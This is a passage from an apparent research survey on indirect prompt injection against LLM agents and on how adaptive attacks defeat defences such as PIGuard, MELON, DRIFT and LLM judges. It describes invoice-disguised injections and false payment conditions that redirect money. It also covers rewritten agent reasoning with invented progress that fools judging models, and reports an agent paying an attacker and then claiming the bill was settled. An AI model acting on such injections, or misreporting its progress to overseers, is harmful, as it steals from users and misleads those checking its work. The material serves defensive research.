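*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which adding short phrases to a text reliably raised its score regardless of its quality. The same phrases worked on many different texts, so an attacker could prepare them in advance. The survey also covers tests on five models and four tasks, in which attacks on the judge's system prompt did about 15 percentage points better on average than attacks inside the text being evaluated. An indirect injection can use only the second, weaker kind of attack, because the attacker can't change the system prompt. In the same tests, a simple injected instruction worked better on every model than a more elaborate technique.

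These results show that language models acting as judges can be manipulated through the text they read, but they don't measure how often such attacks succeed against relevance checks. A judge may be harder to manipulate when it has a clear reference point, and deciding whether a payment serves a request is a better-defined task than grading an essay.

### When the agent repeats the attacker's premise

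An attacker's claim can reach the judging model through the agent's reasoning, even if that model never receives tool outputs. For example, the agent might write that the payee can't credit the bill without a transfer to a second account.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how far judging models rely on an agent's account of what it is doing. The researchers took 800 recordings of web agents, each with screenshots, actions and the agent's written reasoning, and had a language model rewrite only the reasoning. Nine judging models decided whether the agent had completed its task, so any change in the verdict came from the reasoning. In one recording, the user wanted a hot-spring package from 30 March, but the agent clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged the attempt a failure. In the rewritten version, the agent claimed that it had selected 30 March and the system had confirmed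 the date, and the same model judged the attempt a success.

The most damaging rewrites added false claims of progress. For two of the judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, they raised the share of failed attempts that passed as successes by 20 to 30 percentage points. Rewrites that only made the agent sound more competent raised it by 5 to 10 points.

The researchers also tried warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning. The table gives the rise in false successes, in percentage points, when the rewritten reasoning invented progress:

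| Judging model | Standard prompt | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 | 32 |

The warning helped every model in the table, but strong warnings or removing the reasoning also cut the share of real successes the judges recognised by 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers conclude that these measures mostly make a judge stricter and don't make it better at telling real progress from invented progress.

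These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. They were also deciding whether a task was complete rather than whether something was relevant to it. But their test was easier than a relevance check in one respect, because they could compare the agent's claims with the screenshots and its actions. They still accepted many false claims. A judging model that reads about the payee's supposed condition has no evidence that contradicts it.

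A premise can also gain authority as it passes between agents. When Claude Code delegates part of a job to a second agent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message inside that agent, so anything in the instruction looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the delegated task before the second agent starts, when the judging model can still compare it with what the user asked for.

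### Whether a stronger or separate judge solves the problem

An obvious reply to all this is that the judging model should be more capable, or that it should be a second model which the attacker can't reach. The two suggestions help with different causes:

| Cause of misjudgement | More capable judging model | Separate model that receives only the user's messages and the proposed action |
|---|---|---|
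| The attacker supplies the facts | Remains, unless something in the context contradicts him | Removes his false premises, along with any true ones |
| The judging model reads the attacker's text | Probably smaller | Mostly removed |
| Useful steps pass as authorised | Remains, unless the developer sets a stricter standard | Remains, unless the developer sets a stricter standard |
| Any positive score passes | Remains | Remains |
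| The agent repeats the attacker's premise | Smaller | Removed |

A more capable model should be better at noticing contradictions. In *Gaming the Judge*, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini resisted the rewritten reasoning better than most, apparently because they attended more to the screenshots. Extra reasoning also helped Claude Sonnet 4. With about 8,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, the increase in false successes caused by invented progress fell from roughly 36% to 22%. But models with similar accuracy on the original recordings differed widely in how easily the rewrites misled them, so a developer can't pick a robust judge from ordinary test scores.

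Newer models aren't always more resistant either. Xu and colleagues' attack succeeded in 25.0% of settings against GLM-5.1 and 67.9% against the newer GLM-5.3-Flash. They attribute the difference to the older model's tendency to check things locally before acting, while the newer one went ahead with the task. Both models were acting as agents, and a model that only judges might not have the same tendency to push ahead.

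The case for a separate judge is better than the case for a stronger one, at least for actions the user didn't request. If the judging model receives only the user's request and a proposed transfer to an unknown account, its input doesn't include the payee's supposed condition, so the disguise has no effect. Anthropic makes this argument about an agent that reads a file and then sends secret credentials to an outside address. The judging model doesn't need the file, because sending the credentials there conflicts with the user's request whatever the file said. To succeed, an attacker has to mislead the agent into making a tool call that also looks reasonable given only the user's request.

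The attacker may still succeed by changing the account number in the one payment the user requested. A call can also contain the attacker's words, for example in the body of an email or the reference line of a payment. The judging model also cannot see the real conditions any more than the false ones, so if the payee does ask for a deposit first, it cannot tell that deposit from theft.

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) recommends committees of judges built on different models. A committee can help against planted phrases that exploit one model's quirks, since the same phrase may not sway the other judges. It helps much less against a false premise. If five judges read that the payee requires a second transfer, and none has seen the payee's terms, all five can reason correctly from that claim and reach the same wrong verdict.

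They also recommend having judges compare alternatives instead of scoring each one in isolation. For a relevance check, the natural alternative is the same task without the disputed step. The judging model would assess whether the agent can pay the bill without the second transfer, and if that's unclear, the agent could try the ordinary payment first. This takes some time and won't work for every task, but Xu and colleagues built each of their 56 settings so that the agent could finish the task the ordinary way.

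## How adaptive attacks are run against defences, and what they found

An attacker is unlikely to write a convincing false condition for completing the user's task on the first attempt, and may have to revise it several times. Researchers simulate this process with software, and one team also held a prize contest. They have attacked many injection detectors and protective prompts this way, but very few defences that compare an instruction with the user's task.

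### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe a loop that most adaptive attacks share. The attacker proposes candidate texts, tests them on the defended agent, scores the results and revises the most promising ones. The attacker repeats these steps until a text works well enough or the attempts run out.

An attacker can write candidate injections himself, have a language model rewrite his best earlier attempts, or train one to write them by rewarding it for attacks that work. If he has the target model's weights, he can also calculate which changes to individual tokens would make it more likely to give the output he wants.

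*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared token changes with rewriting on 80 pairs of user and injected tasks from AgentDojo. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model with no added defence, rewriting succeeded 45.2% of the time and token changes 24.1%. In a smaller test, choosing the tokens at random worked about as well as calculating them from the model's weights. In this setting, attackers therefore gained little from access to the weights, which they usually don't have for commercial agents.

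Rewriting also produces ordinary prose, which a disguised injection needs. The rewritten attacks that worked on Qwen3-4B often claimed authority, for instance by posing as a system alert, and many succeeded on the first attempt. GPT-5 tended to ignore such orders and continue with the user's task. The injections that succeeded against GPT-5 made use of that task instead of trying to override it. If other capable models behave the same way, an automated search will tend to produce disguised injections even when it isn't designed to. The evidence for this is thin, because fewer than 5% of the attacks on GPT-5 worked.

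An attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded can't tell which failures came close, and Nasr and colleagues argue that he is then more or less guessing. They have a second language model grade each attempt from 1 to 10, so that a near miss ranks above a complete failure. But the grades can be wrong. Only 52% of the attacks on Qwen3-4B that Hofer and colleagues' grading model predicted would succeed did so. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacking model got a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

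### Feedback and number of attempts

Ma and colleagues study an attacker who gets far less feedback. Their software, AutoDojo, takes known injections, puts each where the agent will read it, and ranks them by the number of user requests in which they succeed. A language model uses the ranking to guess what kind of defence is in use and writes one new injection, which AutoDojo adds to the ranking. After six rounds, AutoDojo returns the best new injection. Counting successes over several requests partly solves the problem of identical failures, because an injection that succeeds in five requests ranks above one that succeeds in only one.

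AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time against PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences from tool outputs, on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. When Ma and colleagues also gave the attacking model the classifier's scores and the reason for each failure, the rate fell to 23.4%. With this feedback, the attacking model mostly optimised its texts to get past the filter, and they no longer had much effect on the agent. More rounds raised the success rate slightly, from 26.0% after two to 30.8% after twelve.

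The number of attempts also affects what a success rate means. If every attempt worked with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but Hofer and colleagues' results show a similar gap between the average success rate and the chance of at least one success. Their best attack on GPT-5 had an average success rate of 4.7%, yet over four separate searches it worked at least once on 30% of the task pairs. The average is more useful to a user who wants to know whether today's bill is safe, while the 30% is more useful to someone protecting an agent from an attacker with plenty of time.

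A better attacking model can matter even more than extra attempts. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini to write injections meant to work across many tasks, the attack success rate rose from 10.7% to 45.2% against Qwen3-4B, and from 0.4% to 4.7% against GPT-5. A defence's measured success rate may therefore go out of date as attackers get better models, even if the defence and the agent stay the same.

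### Prompts, training and detectors

The first adaptive tests on tool-using agents came in March 2025. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) attacked eight defences: three detectors, four changes to the text the agent receives, and one round of protective training. They used 100 test cases from the InjecAgent benchmark and two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. Without defences, the original attacks succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent, and most of the defences lowered these rates. The researchers then added a string of tokens to the attacks and optimised it against each defence. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence.

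Attacks succeeded much more often when the string was tailored to the defence. One detector flags text that a language model finds improbable, which catches the gibberish that token-by-token optimisation tends to produce. On Vicuna, optimising the strings to get past this detector raised their success rate from 24% to 76%. Another defence uses a language model to check whether a tool output contains an attack. On the Vicuna agent, it flagged 34% of the original attacks and almost none of those revised to evade it. This is direct evidence that attackers can control the verdict of a model that reads their text, at least if they have its weights.

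These attackers had full access to the agent, the defence and the prompts, so they knew much more than a stranger who edits a bill would. Their strings also steered only the agent's first step. On the Vicuna agent, attacks succeeded 90% of the time on average when they needed a single harmful action, but 68% of the time when they had to find private data and then send it somewhere. The strings didn't try to connect the injected task with the user's, so the results show little about disguised injections.

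Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences in October 2025 and report success rates above 90% for most of them. Two of the twelve are meant to stop jailbreaks, and two others were tested on text tasks without tools. The remaining eight ran on AgentDojo. The table compares AgentDojo's stock attack with Nasr and colleagues' automated search, for seven of these defences on two models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
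|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

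The eighth is Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. The search raised the attack success rate against it from 5% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues also used Meta SecAlign as an agent model for the other defences. Their 1% static rate for the prompt-based defences comes from combining it with spotlighting, and the adaptive rate for that combination was 99%.

Nasr and colleagues report attack success rates above 95% against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. That is roughly right for three of the four models they tested, but on GPT-5 Mini the rates were 47% against spotlighting and 69% against prompt sandwiching. They conclude that these prompt-based defences add no robustness, yet the success rate on GPT-5 Mini was 75% without spotlighting. The attack search gives different results from run to run, so the difference may overstate the benefit of spotlighting, and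 they expect that a larger budget would raise the success rate.

Of the defences in the table, MELON comes closest to testing whether an action depends on the user's task. It first runs the agent normally, then runs it again with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool outputs. If any of the same tool calls appear in the second run, MELON flags an injection, because the summary request didn't require those calls. An injection that simply orders the agent to send money should produce the transfer in both runs, so MELON should detect it. MELON may miss an injection that states a false condition for paying a bill, because the second run no longer includes the user's request to pay it.

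The search succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B even without a description of MELON, finding texts that took effect only in the normal run. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to chance, but an injection tied to the user's task would naturally behave this way. When they described MELON to the attacking model, it learned to write texts that told a summarising agent to do something harmless, and the success rate rose to 95%.

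### What AutoDojo did to the filters

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five main models, using 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. Four of the defences are filters that remove suspicious text before the agent reads it. The table gives the success rates of static and adaptive attacks against two of them. DataFilter is a language model that reads the user's request along with each tool output and deletes any instructions it classifies as injected.

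| Agent model | No defence | PIGuard | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% → 52.4% | 0.0% → 28.0% | 12.6% → 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% → 34.7% | 0.0% → 4.6% | 14.4% → 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% → 16.5% | 0.0% → 10.5% | 2.3% → 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% → 8.7% | 0.0% → 5.1% | 0.8% → 4.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% → 1.8% | 0.0% → 0.8% | 0.0% → 1.5% |

PIGuard would look perfect on all five models in a static test. But PIGuard also removes a lot of text that the agent needs, which lowered clean utility on GPT-4o-mini from 66.7% to 43.9%. DataFilter reduced utility much less but let more attacks through.

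On some undefended models, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. AutoDojo must return a new text even if one of the old ones works better, and its subtler texts are less effective on models that obey blunt commands. A real attacker could use whichever text worked best, so their success rate should be at least as high as the higher of the two attacks' rates.

One of AutoDojo's successful attacks used the bill from the running example. The static injection was obviously a message to the assistant, and PIGuard removed nearly all of it. AutoDojo's version looked like the contents of an invoice, with a small fee and a new account for the payee. PIGuard found no sentence that resembled an instruction and passed the whole text to GPT-4o-mini. The payment appeared to be exactly what the user had requested, and the model paid the attacker and reported that the bill was settled.

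This case was easier for the attacker than the running example, though, because the fault that Bhagwatkar and colleagues found in the task left the agent with no genuine payee to compare with the attacker's account. An agent that found both accounts in the file might have noticed that something was wrong.

Ma and colleagues got a similar result for PIGuard with a more capable model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The static attack succeeded in under 10% of cases without a defence and in none with PIGuard, but AutoDojo succeeded in 8.2% with PIGuard. PIGuard also cut clean utility from 89.5% to 54.4%.

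### People against the automated search

Nasr and colleagues also invited people to attack some of the same defences. More than 500 took part, competing for $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed a text, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. Nobody told them which defence they faced, if any. They scored only if the agent did the injected task and also finished the user's task, whereas the automated search only had to achieve the injected task.

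The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common. Together, the contest participants succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of them might try a scenario that the search attempted only once. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

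Most submissions failed. Against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 0.4% succeeded, compared with 11.1% with no defence. In several other pairings, submissions succeeded more often against the defended agent. For example, 43.7% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Spotlighting is unlikely to have made the model so much weaker. Different people may have attempted the two challenges, or participants may have reused what they had learned, so these percentages are a poor measure of a defence's strength.

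The contest still shows that a failed automated search is weak evidence of safety. In nearly a third of the shared scenarios, the search failed but at least one person succeeded.

### DRIFT, a defence that judges conflict with the task

DRIFT, which Hao Li and colleagues published in 2025, is the closest to a relevance check of the defences in these tests. According to Ma and colleagues, it uses a second language model to plan which tool calls the user's request should need. That model then checks whether each action the agent proposes follows the plan. DRIFT also has a language model judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task.

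The plan for paying the bill would presumably be to open the file and make one payment. The stranger's second transfer isn't in that plan, so DRIFT could block it even if the agent accepts the false condition. A changed account number in the one planned payment is harder to catch, because the agent still opens the file and pays once. The judge of conflict may not help either, because an instruction that claims to help pay the bill doesn't appear to conflict with paying it.

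Ma and colleagues' results for DRIFT on AgentDojo were:

| Agent model | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack without DRIFT | Clean utility without DRIFT | Clean utility with DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 6.4% | 52.4% | 66.7% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.9% | 9.0% | 34.7% | 63.2% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 1.3% | 2.8% | 16.5% | 89.5% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.3% | 1.0% | 8.7% | 77.2% | 50.9% |
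| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 70.2% | 45.6% |

Against DRIFT, the adaptive attack at least doubled the success rate on every model. On GPT-4o-mini, successful attacks rose from about 10 to 25 out of 389. Without DRIFT, the adaptive attack succeeded about 204 times, so DRIFT still stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. PIGuard let through 109 on the same model.

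DRIFT reduced clean utility by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, but raised it slightly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, by two tasks out of 57. It did worse on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, where clean utility fell from 46.7% to 18.3% on GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 18.3% on Gemini. The adaptive attack again had roughly double the static attack's success rate there, reaching 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini and 5.9% on Gemini.

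The measured success rates for adaptive attacks on DRIFT are probably too low. To save money, Ma and colleagues optimised their injections against a version of DRIFT that used an open model as its second model, then measured success against a version that used GPT-4o instead. Injections optimised directly against the GPT-4o version would probably succeed more often. One of the older adaptive attacks also succeeded more often than AutoDojo against DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini, so AutoDojo didn't find the best attack available.

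It is also unclear which part of DRIFT failed, because the success rates cover the whole system. Ma and colleagues suggest that AutoDojo generally does better against defences that rely on a model's judgement while the agent runs, and they point to DRIFT's judge of conflict. An attack may have misled that judge, but it may instead have misled only the agent into changing a value in a planned call.

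As with Task Shield, many of the successful attacks were in banking (15 of 25 on GPT-4o-mini and five of six on Claude Haiku 4.5). But AutoDojo also did best in banking against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, so the agent must be part of the explanation.

### Pure relevance checks remain largely untested

There seems to be no published adaptive test of Task Shield, or of any other defence that consists only of a relevance check, although a small or recent one would be easy to miss. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, but not Task Shield. Ma and colleagues discuss it as earlier work but didn't include it in the ten defences they tested. The available evidence on Task Shield therefore seems to be limited to the static results that Jia and colleagues published in 2024.

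He and colleagues describe an attack that presents the injected task as urgent data the agent is supposed to pass on, and they argue that prompt-based defences, including Task Shield, are vulnerable to it. But they overlook Task Shield's check on tool calls, so their argument can't replace a measurement. They also compare static and adaptive attacks on their own defence, which makes the model justify each action in terms of the user's request.

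Apollo Research's test of Claude Code's auto mode comes closer, because Apollo found attacks that got past a working check. But Anthropic reported how many of these attacks an updated check caught, which doesn't measure how often an adaptive attacker succeeds overall.

The results for filters shouldn't be used to fill this gap. PIGuard looks for sentences that resemble injected instructions and doesn't take the user's task into account, so an attacker can evade it by writing in the style of an invoice. Changing the style wouldn't be enough against a relevance check that was given both the user's request and a transfer to an unknown account. DataFilter does use the user's request, and AutoDojo still raised its failure rate to 33.4% on GPT-4o-mini. But DataFilter edits text before the agent acts and doesn't decide whether to approve the transfer.

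Even so, a relevance check wouldn't necessarily do better than a filter. The invoice that got past PIGuard might well get past Task Shield too, since the user asked for the account on the bill to be paid.

Researchers could settle much of this with existing software. AutoDojo treats the agent and its defence as a single black box and needs only a count of successful attacks, so researchers could use it to run the same attack on an agent defended by Task Shield. The main obstacle may be the cost of the extra model calls.

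### Comparing the success rates

The published rates for a single detector can differ enormously. Nasr and colleagues got past PIGuard in 71% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Ma and colleagues managed 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Protect AI, the figures are 90% and 6.4%. The two models differ, but so does almost everything else about the tests:

| Test | What the attacker has to go on | Test cases | Agent models |
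|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Weights and prompts of the agent and the defence | 100, drawn at random | Vicuna-7B, Llama 3 8B |
| Nasr and colleagues, search | Agent's outputs, detector scores and a grade | 80, without banking | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Meta SecAlign |
| Hofer and colleagues | Weights, or the agent's replies and tool calls with a grade | 80, chosen by hand | Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B, GPT-5 |
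| Ma and colleagues | Number of successes | 389, without workspace | Five main models, from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Haiku 4.5 |

The tests also measure success differently. Nasr and colleagues' search could produce a separate text for each scenario, and they counted a scenario as broken if any text worked within 800 queries. Ma and colleagues wrote one text for many user requests and counted the share of cases in which the finished text worked. Ma and colleagues' rate would be lower even if the two attackers were equally skilled.

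The results also depend on which cases are tested. Nasr and colleagues left out banking because they consider it less realistic, although banking was where AutoDojo did best against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, succeeding in 56.3% of cases. Ma and colleagues left out the workspace because the agents could not handle its long documents and completed neither the user's task nor the injected one in 52.9% of cases. With only 80 cases, a rate of 71% also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

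Defences are also hard to evaluate on models that already resist the attacks. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases with no defence, so nearly any defence would get an excellent static score. Even under the adaptive attack, DRIFT reduced successes on this model only from seven to six out of 389, and it lowered clean utility by 25 points. DRIFT might still help this model against a stronger attack.

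Resistance to a static attack is weak evidence of resistance to an adaptive one. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, AgentDojo's stock attack never succeeded against the undefended GPT-5 Mini, but their adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A defence tested on that model with only the stock attack would have shown a 0% attack success rate even if it did nothing.

Results on small or older models don't reliably carry over to other models. Hofer and colleagues took token strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them elsewhere. The strings still succeeded in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts on larger Qwen models, but in under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the strings were near-gibberish. A plausible false condition may transfer better, because it exploits a gap in what the agent knows rather than one model's quirks.

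The most reliable comparisons are between defences that faced the same attack on the same model. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 46.8% of cases against spotlighting, 33.4% against DataFilter, 28.0% against PIGuard and 6.4% against DRIFT. Ma and colleagues ran each test only once and warn against interpreting small differences, but the gap between DRIFT and the filters is much too large to be explained by variation between runs.

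## Requests that leave the action to outside content

A user who asks an agent to pay a bill has named the action, so a relevance check can compare a second transfer with the payment the user ordered. If the user instead asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the actions are written in the list, and an agent that ignored all instructions in outside text would fail at the task.

### When a relevance check must accept instructions from a tool

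Jia and colleagues give two examples of what a tool output can add to a task. In one, a user asks for a dentist's appointment and the agent looks up the dentist's contact details. The details are new, but the user has already said what to do with them. In the other, the user writes "Complete my to-do list tasks", and a tool returns two tasks that the request didn't mention, paying the electricity bill and buying groceries.

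Task Shield has to let through both the electricity bill and a payment that a stranger adds to the list for himself. Paying the electricity bill contributes to the user's request because it is on the list, and the same is true of anything added later. A judging model that applies Task Shield's definition faithfully should therefore give the stranger's payment a high score.

The to-do list is easier for the stranger to exploit than the bill, where he had to invent a reason why payment required a second transfer. The user's request already provides a reason to act on the list, so the stranger only has to write in the same place and style as the owner.

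### The argument from identical text

Suppose the list contains an instruction to send $200 to a certain account for the plumber. Either the owner or a stranger could have written it, and the user's request and the rest of the list would be the same either way.

1. The judging model's verdict depends only on its input.
2. The input is identical in the two cases.
3. The verdict is therefore the same in both, or, if the model's answers vary from run to run, it approves the line equally often in both.
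4. The correct verdict is to approve the owner's line and block the stranger's.
5. The model must therefore get at least one of the cases wrong some of the time.

If the model approves the line with probability a, it wrongly approves the stranger's line with probability a and wrongly blocks the owner's with probability 1 − a. The two error rates add up to

a + (1 − a) = 1

whatever a is. A stricter standard only exchanges one error for the other. A more capable model can't reduce the total, and neither can a committee of models that all read the same text. Something in the input has to differ between the two cases. It could be provenance, meaning a record of who wrote the line, or it could be an answer from the user, who knows what he put on his list. Ma and colleagues make the same assumption in their threat model, where the agent can't tell from the text alone whether an adversary wrote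 it.

The argument describes the worst case, in which the stranger writes exactly what the owner might have written. He can't always do that, because he wants something in particular. Bayes' rule shows how much this helps the judging model:

P(stranger wrote it | line) = s × q / (s × q + (1 − s) × p)

Here s is the share of lists that a stranger has tampered with, q is the chance that a tampered list contains a line like this one, and p is the chance that an honest list does. If p equals q, the probability that this list was tampered with is still s, so the line is no evidence either way. If no owner would ever write such a line, p is zero and the probability is 1, so the model can safely block it.

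If s is 1% and q is 50% (both invented values), a payment to a plumber that appears on 5% of honest lists has a 9% chance of being the stranger's. A line asking the agent to email all the user's passwords to an outside address might appear on only one honest list in 10,000, which gives it a 98% chance of being the stranger's. A judging model with common sense can catch the password line from its content alone.

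But Siu and colleagues' examples suggest that few of the actions attackers want are that implausible. The judging model also can't identify the stranger by his account number, since it has probably never encountered his account or the plumber's.

The argument also assumes that an attacker can write in the same place as the content's owner. *AgentDyn* criticises AgentDojo for allowing this. One AgentDojo task sends the agent to the personal website of Dora, a harmless character, and the benchmark puts the attacker's text in the body of her page. A defence can't tell whether Dora or an attacker wrote the instruction. AgentDyn restricts attackers on web pages to the advertising banner, which a model can recognise from the page's code. It also keeps some real sender addresses, such as GitHub's official one, because an email from an official domain deserves more trust than one from a personal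 account. These clues are crude evidence of provenance, and they stop working if an attacker can write in the trusted part of the page.

Finally, the judging model may have other information. If the owner paid the same plumber at the same account in March, the owner's payment history supports the line. An operator can also block every payment to a new account. This stops the stranger without identifying him, but it also blocks the owner's first payment to a real plumber.

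Asking the user whether an instruction is genuine settles the question only if he knows the answer. He can recognise a line on his own list, but if he told the agent to follow the instructions in a letter from his landlord, he may have to ring the landlord to check them.

In a small informal test described in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, for a complete answer sheet to an algebra quiz. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge, but one version of the PDF also contained a sixth problem that software could read and people couldn't see. Both assistants solved it, even though both pointed out that it wasn't on the printed page. Neither complied with a hidden request for a cryptographic signature. Howard ran each version only once per assistant, and solving an extra quadratic equation is harmless. Still, the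 assistants seem to have rejected the hidden requests that looked out of place in a quiz and accepted the one that looked like a quiz question.

### Three types of request

Ma and colleagues sort user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. The table gives their three types, with the number of tasks and attacked cases in the parts of AgentDojo they used:

| Type | What the user fixes | Example | User tasks | Attacked cases |
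|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | The action and its details | Change my address to 1234 Maple Street | 17 | 127 |
| Parameter-open | The action, but not all its details | Pay the bill in a named file | 36 | 238 |
| Action-open | Neither | Do all the tasks on my to-do list at a web address | 4 | 24 |

The request about the bill in the running example is therefore parameter-open. Fully specified requests also include questions that only require reading, such as how much the user spent in March.

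The researchers sorted the tasks by hand and acknowledge that not everyone would agree with every decision. Small differences in wording can change a task's type. In two of the banking tasks, the user sends the agent to the same file of landlord's notices. In one, the user asks the agent to adjust the rent payment accordingly, which is parameter-open. In the other, the user asks it to follow the instructions precisely, which is action-open. In one of the four action-open tasks, the user only asks the agent to read a web page. Someone else might call that task fully specified, and it accounts for five of the 24 cases.

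The attack success rates on GPT-4o-mini were:

| Defence | Attack | Action-open | Parameter-open | Fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Static | 87.5% | 63.9% | 43.3% |
| None | Adaptive | 79.2% | 60.5% | 32.3% |
| PIGuard | Static | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard | Adaptive | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% |
| DataFilter | Static | 16.7% | 16.4% | 4.7% |
| DataFilter | Adaptive | 54.2% | 38.2% | 20.5% |
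| DRIFT | Static | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| DRIFT | Adaptive | 4.2% | 8.0% | 3.9% |

Ma and colleagues explain the filters' results much as argued above. When the user leaves the action to outside content, an injection no longer has to look like an instruction, so it can pass as ordinary data.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap already appears with no defence and the static attack, which isn't written to look like an item on a list. An agent may be more likely to obey any instruction it finds after the user has told it to follow what it reads.

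The types are also unevenly spread over the benchmark's settings, which exaggerates some of the differences in success rate. Travel has no action-open tasks, but it supplies 91 of the 127 fully specified cases, and only 12 of the 140 adaptive attacks there got past PIGuard. At least 10 of the 22 successes against fully specified requests must therefore have come from banking, which has just 36 such cases. This puts banking's success rate on these requests at 28% or more, compared with 17.3% overall. Similar arithmetic for Slack gives at least 27% on action-open requests and at most 13% on parameter-open ones. Action-open requests therefore still have the higher rate within Slack, but the overall difference between 54.2% and 17.3% is partly due to differences between settings.

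The pattern is weaker in more resistant models. On GPT-5.4-mini without a defence, the static attack succeeded in 25.0% of action-open cases, 8.0% of parameter-open cases and 1.6% of fully specified ones. On Claude Haiku 4.5, only seven adaptive attacks succeeded, all on parameter-open requests.

The researchers repeated the comparison on AgentDyn, which has 114 action-open cases instead of 24. With no defence, the adaptive attack's success rates on GPT-4o-mini were 81.6% for action-open requests, 69.4% for parameter-open and 26.1% for fully specified. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack succeeded most often on parameter-open requests, at 65.5%, against 52.6% for action-open and 23.6% for fully specified. In AgentDyn's daily-life setting, the rates for the three types hardly differed on GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suspect that the agent follows much the same steps there whatever the request,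 and so encounters injections equally often.

Together, the two benchmarks give fairly good evidence that fully specified requests are safer than the others, but weaker evidence that leaving the action open is riskier than leaving only the details open.

DRIFT is an exception to the pattern because only one of the 24 adaptive attacks on action-open requests succeeded against it. For many of these requests, DRIFT's plan contains only tools that read data, so an injected payment falls outside the plan however the attacker words it. But a payment on the owner's own list also falls outside the plan.

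### Honest instructions from strangers

A defence can score well on AgentDojo by treating every instruction in a tool output as hostile, because the benchmark contains few such instructions that the agent needs. According to *AgentDyn*, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to revise its plan after reading something. All 60 of AgentDyn's tasks require this, and each has at least one helpful third-party instruction on the path the agent must take.

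Many of these helpful instructions state genuine conditions for completing a task. A shop won't complete an order until the buyer enters the one-time password it emailed. A code repository rejects an upload with a message to download the latest version first. The false condition on the doctored bill takes the same form, so a relevance check that learned to reject such claims would also prevent the agent from completing legitimate purchases.

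Even a fully specified request can depend on outside text. One AgentDyn user asks the agent to change his password to a given word. Ma and colleagues class this request as fully specified, but the shop may ask for a one-time password before it makes the change. The user has specified the action he wants but not the steps it requires, which the agent learns from outside text.

The table shows how GPT-4o performed on AgentDyn under the stock attack. CaMeL is a defence that turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside content.

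| Defence | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Restricting tools to those the task needs | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
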